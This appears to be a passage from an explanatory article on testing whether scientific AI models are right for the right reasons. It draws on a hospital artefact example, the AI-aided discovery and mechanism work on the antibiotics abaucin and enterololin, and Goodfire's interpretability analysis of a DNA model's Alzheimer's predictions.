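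Collecting separate data isn't always enough either. Suppose two teams in the hospital example use different patients from the original hospital. Given plenty of data, both will learn the same three-feature model, which fails at the hospital with reversed routing. Now suppose one team had trained its model at that hospital instead:

| Where the team trained its model | Weight on exposure | Weight on symptom | Weight on marker |
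|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Hospital with reversed routing | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The models agree about the exposure and the symptom but disagree about the marker, which suggests that the marker is an artefact. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the teams' data have different weaknesses. If every hospital used the same brand of scanner, though, all the models could learn the same artefact.

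Models can also share a theory. Scientists often train neural networks to imitate slow simulations, and Hogg and Villar warn that this amplifies confirmation bias. The network's predictions will tend to agree with the theory behind the simulation because the network was trained on the simulation's output.

A difference between two models' internal representations doesn't prove that either model is wrong. Liu and colleagues' Kepler-like and Newton-like networks represented orbits differently, but both predicted them well, and each captured something true.

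### Two antibiotics

Antibiotics are a good case for following a model from prediction to mechanism, because researchers can quickly test in the lab whether a molecule stops bacteria growing. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues reported that a neural network had helped them find halicin, a compound first investigated as a diabetes drug. Stokes's group used a similar approach to find abaucin in 2023. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the work proceeded.

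The group tested a collection of molecules on *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that often resists antibiotics, and trained a model to predict which molecules would stop its growth. They then applied the model to more than 6,500 other molecules, narrowed the results to nine, and chose abaucin. About 2 micrograms of abaucin per millilitre stopped the bacteria from growing, while several other species were unaffected. By then the group knew the prediction was right, but did not know how the drug worked.

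To find out how abaucin works, researchers grew bacteria that could survive it and looked for changes in their DNA. The mutations were next to a gene for part of the Lol system, which carries lipoproteins (proteins with fats attached) to the cell's outer membrane. Measurements of gene activity also indicated that abaucin disrupted this transport. Abaucin reduced infection in mice when researchers applied it directly to a wound.

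Identifying the target explained why abaucin works, but not why the model predicted that it would. The training labels recorded only whether a molecule stopped growth. The prediction might have been based on the part of abaucin that disrupts the Lol system, or on a part that doesn't affect the bacteria but happened to be common among the active molecules. Hogg and Villar note that a scientific discovery is valid if experiments confirm it, regardless of where the hypothesis came from, so abaucin's value doesn't depend on which part led to the prediction.

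Chemists could test the model's reasons by altering one part of abaucin at a time and comparing the predicted activity with the measured activity. If the same alterations lowered both, the model could be called right for the right reasons, at least for similar molecules. This is the input test from the discussion of counterfactuals, and it is feasible here because a laboratory can correctly label each altered molecule by measuring its activity, even if nobody knows the mechanism.

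A model helped find the mechanism of the antibiotic enterololin. Catacutan, Tran and colleagues report in *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic* that they found the compound itself by testing 10,747 molecules on a strain of *E. coli* associated with inflammatory bowel disease. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*, DiffDock, a program that predicts how small molecules fit into proteins, then took a few minutes to predict that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins in the Lol system.

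Stokes told ContagionLive (2025) that people can't assume such models are right, but that the prediction took the guesswork out of the next steps. The team grew bacteria that resisted the drug and found most of the mutations in the genes *lolC* and *lolE*. They also measured which genes the drug switched on or off, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the amount of the suspected target. All three experiments pointed to the Lol system. The work took about six months, whereas identifying a drug's mechanism often takes 18 months to two years.

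The mutations are strong evidence because the prediction came first and, with thousands of genes in *E. coli*, could easily have failed. But the success can't be credited to DiffDock alone, because Catacutan and colleagues also used the molecule's chemical structure to guide their search, and research on abaucin had already drawn attention to the Lol system.

Resistant bacteria confirmed DiffDock's prediction that enterololin targets LolCDE. DiffDock's reason for the prediction was a particular position in which the molecule fits the protein. The resistant bacteria don't confirm that position, because a mutation can cause resistance without being where the drug binds. To confirm the position, researchers would need a detailed image of enterololin attached to LolCDE.

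### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The evidence is much more preliminary in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, examined Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente that was trained on human DNA and the chemical tags attached to it. Prima Mente used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

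Earlier research had connected Alzheimer's with changes in the chemical tags, so Goodfire expected the model to rely on those. But they found that nine internal features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the lengths of the fragments. To test the role of fragment length without the large model, they calculated seven measures of length for each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 possible features. They then resampled the training data, kept the 11 features selected most consistently, and used them in a simple statistical model.

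They then tested the simple model on 25 people from another group of patients and volunteers, and compared it with models that used other information:

| Information used | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Fragment lengths | 0.78 (0.56–0.95) |
| Chemical tags | 0.55 (0.29–0.79) |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 (0.31–0.78) |
| All three | 0.84 (0.66–0.97) |

The model based on fragment lengths did better than guessing in a new environment, but with so few people the intervals are wide and overlap. Goodfire tested its final classifier on Parkinson's disease data, where its AUC was 0.51. This negative control suggests that the classifier had not simply learned a general sign of brain disease. The result is weaker evidence against an artefact, because an artefact in the Alzheimer's data might be absent from the Parkinson's data.

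Goodfire say that fragment length might reflect the disease or might be correlated with something else, such as how people collected the data. Suppose clinics left patients' blood standing longer than other people's before processing it, and cells broke down in the tubes. The two groups' fragment lengths could then differ even if the disease had no effect on them.

Researchers could test for this without knowing anything about the cause of Alzheimer's. They could divide each healthy volunteer's blood into several tubes, process the tubes after different delays, and see whether the model's predictions changed. They could also shuffle the diagnoses of the original 81 people many times, repeat the whole selection from 2,478 features after each shuffle, and count how often the resulting model did as well as the original on the other 25 people.

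Researchers cannot yet say that Pleiades is right for the right reasons about Alzheimer's. If fragment lengths keep predicting the disease in large groups from many clinics, and the predictions do not depend on how the blood is handled, doctors will have good grounds to rely on the predictions for diagnosis. To say that the model has detected part of the disease process, researchers would also need experiments showing that the disease changes how DNA breaks up. The model would still fail the strict causal criterion, because fragment length would be an effect of the disease.
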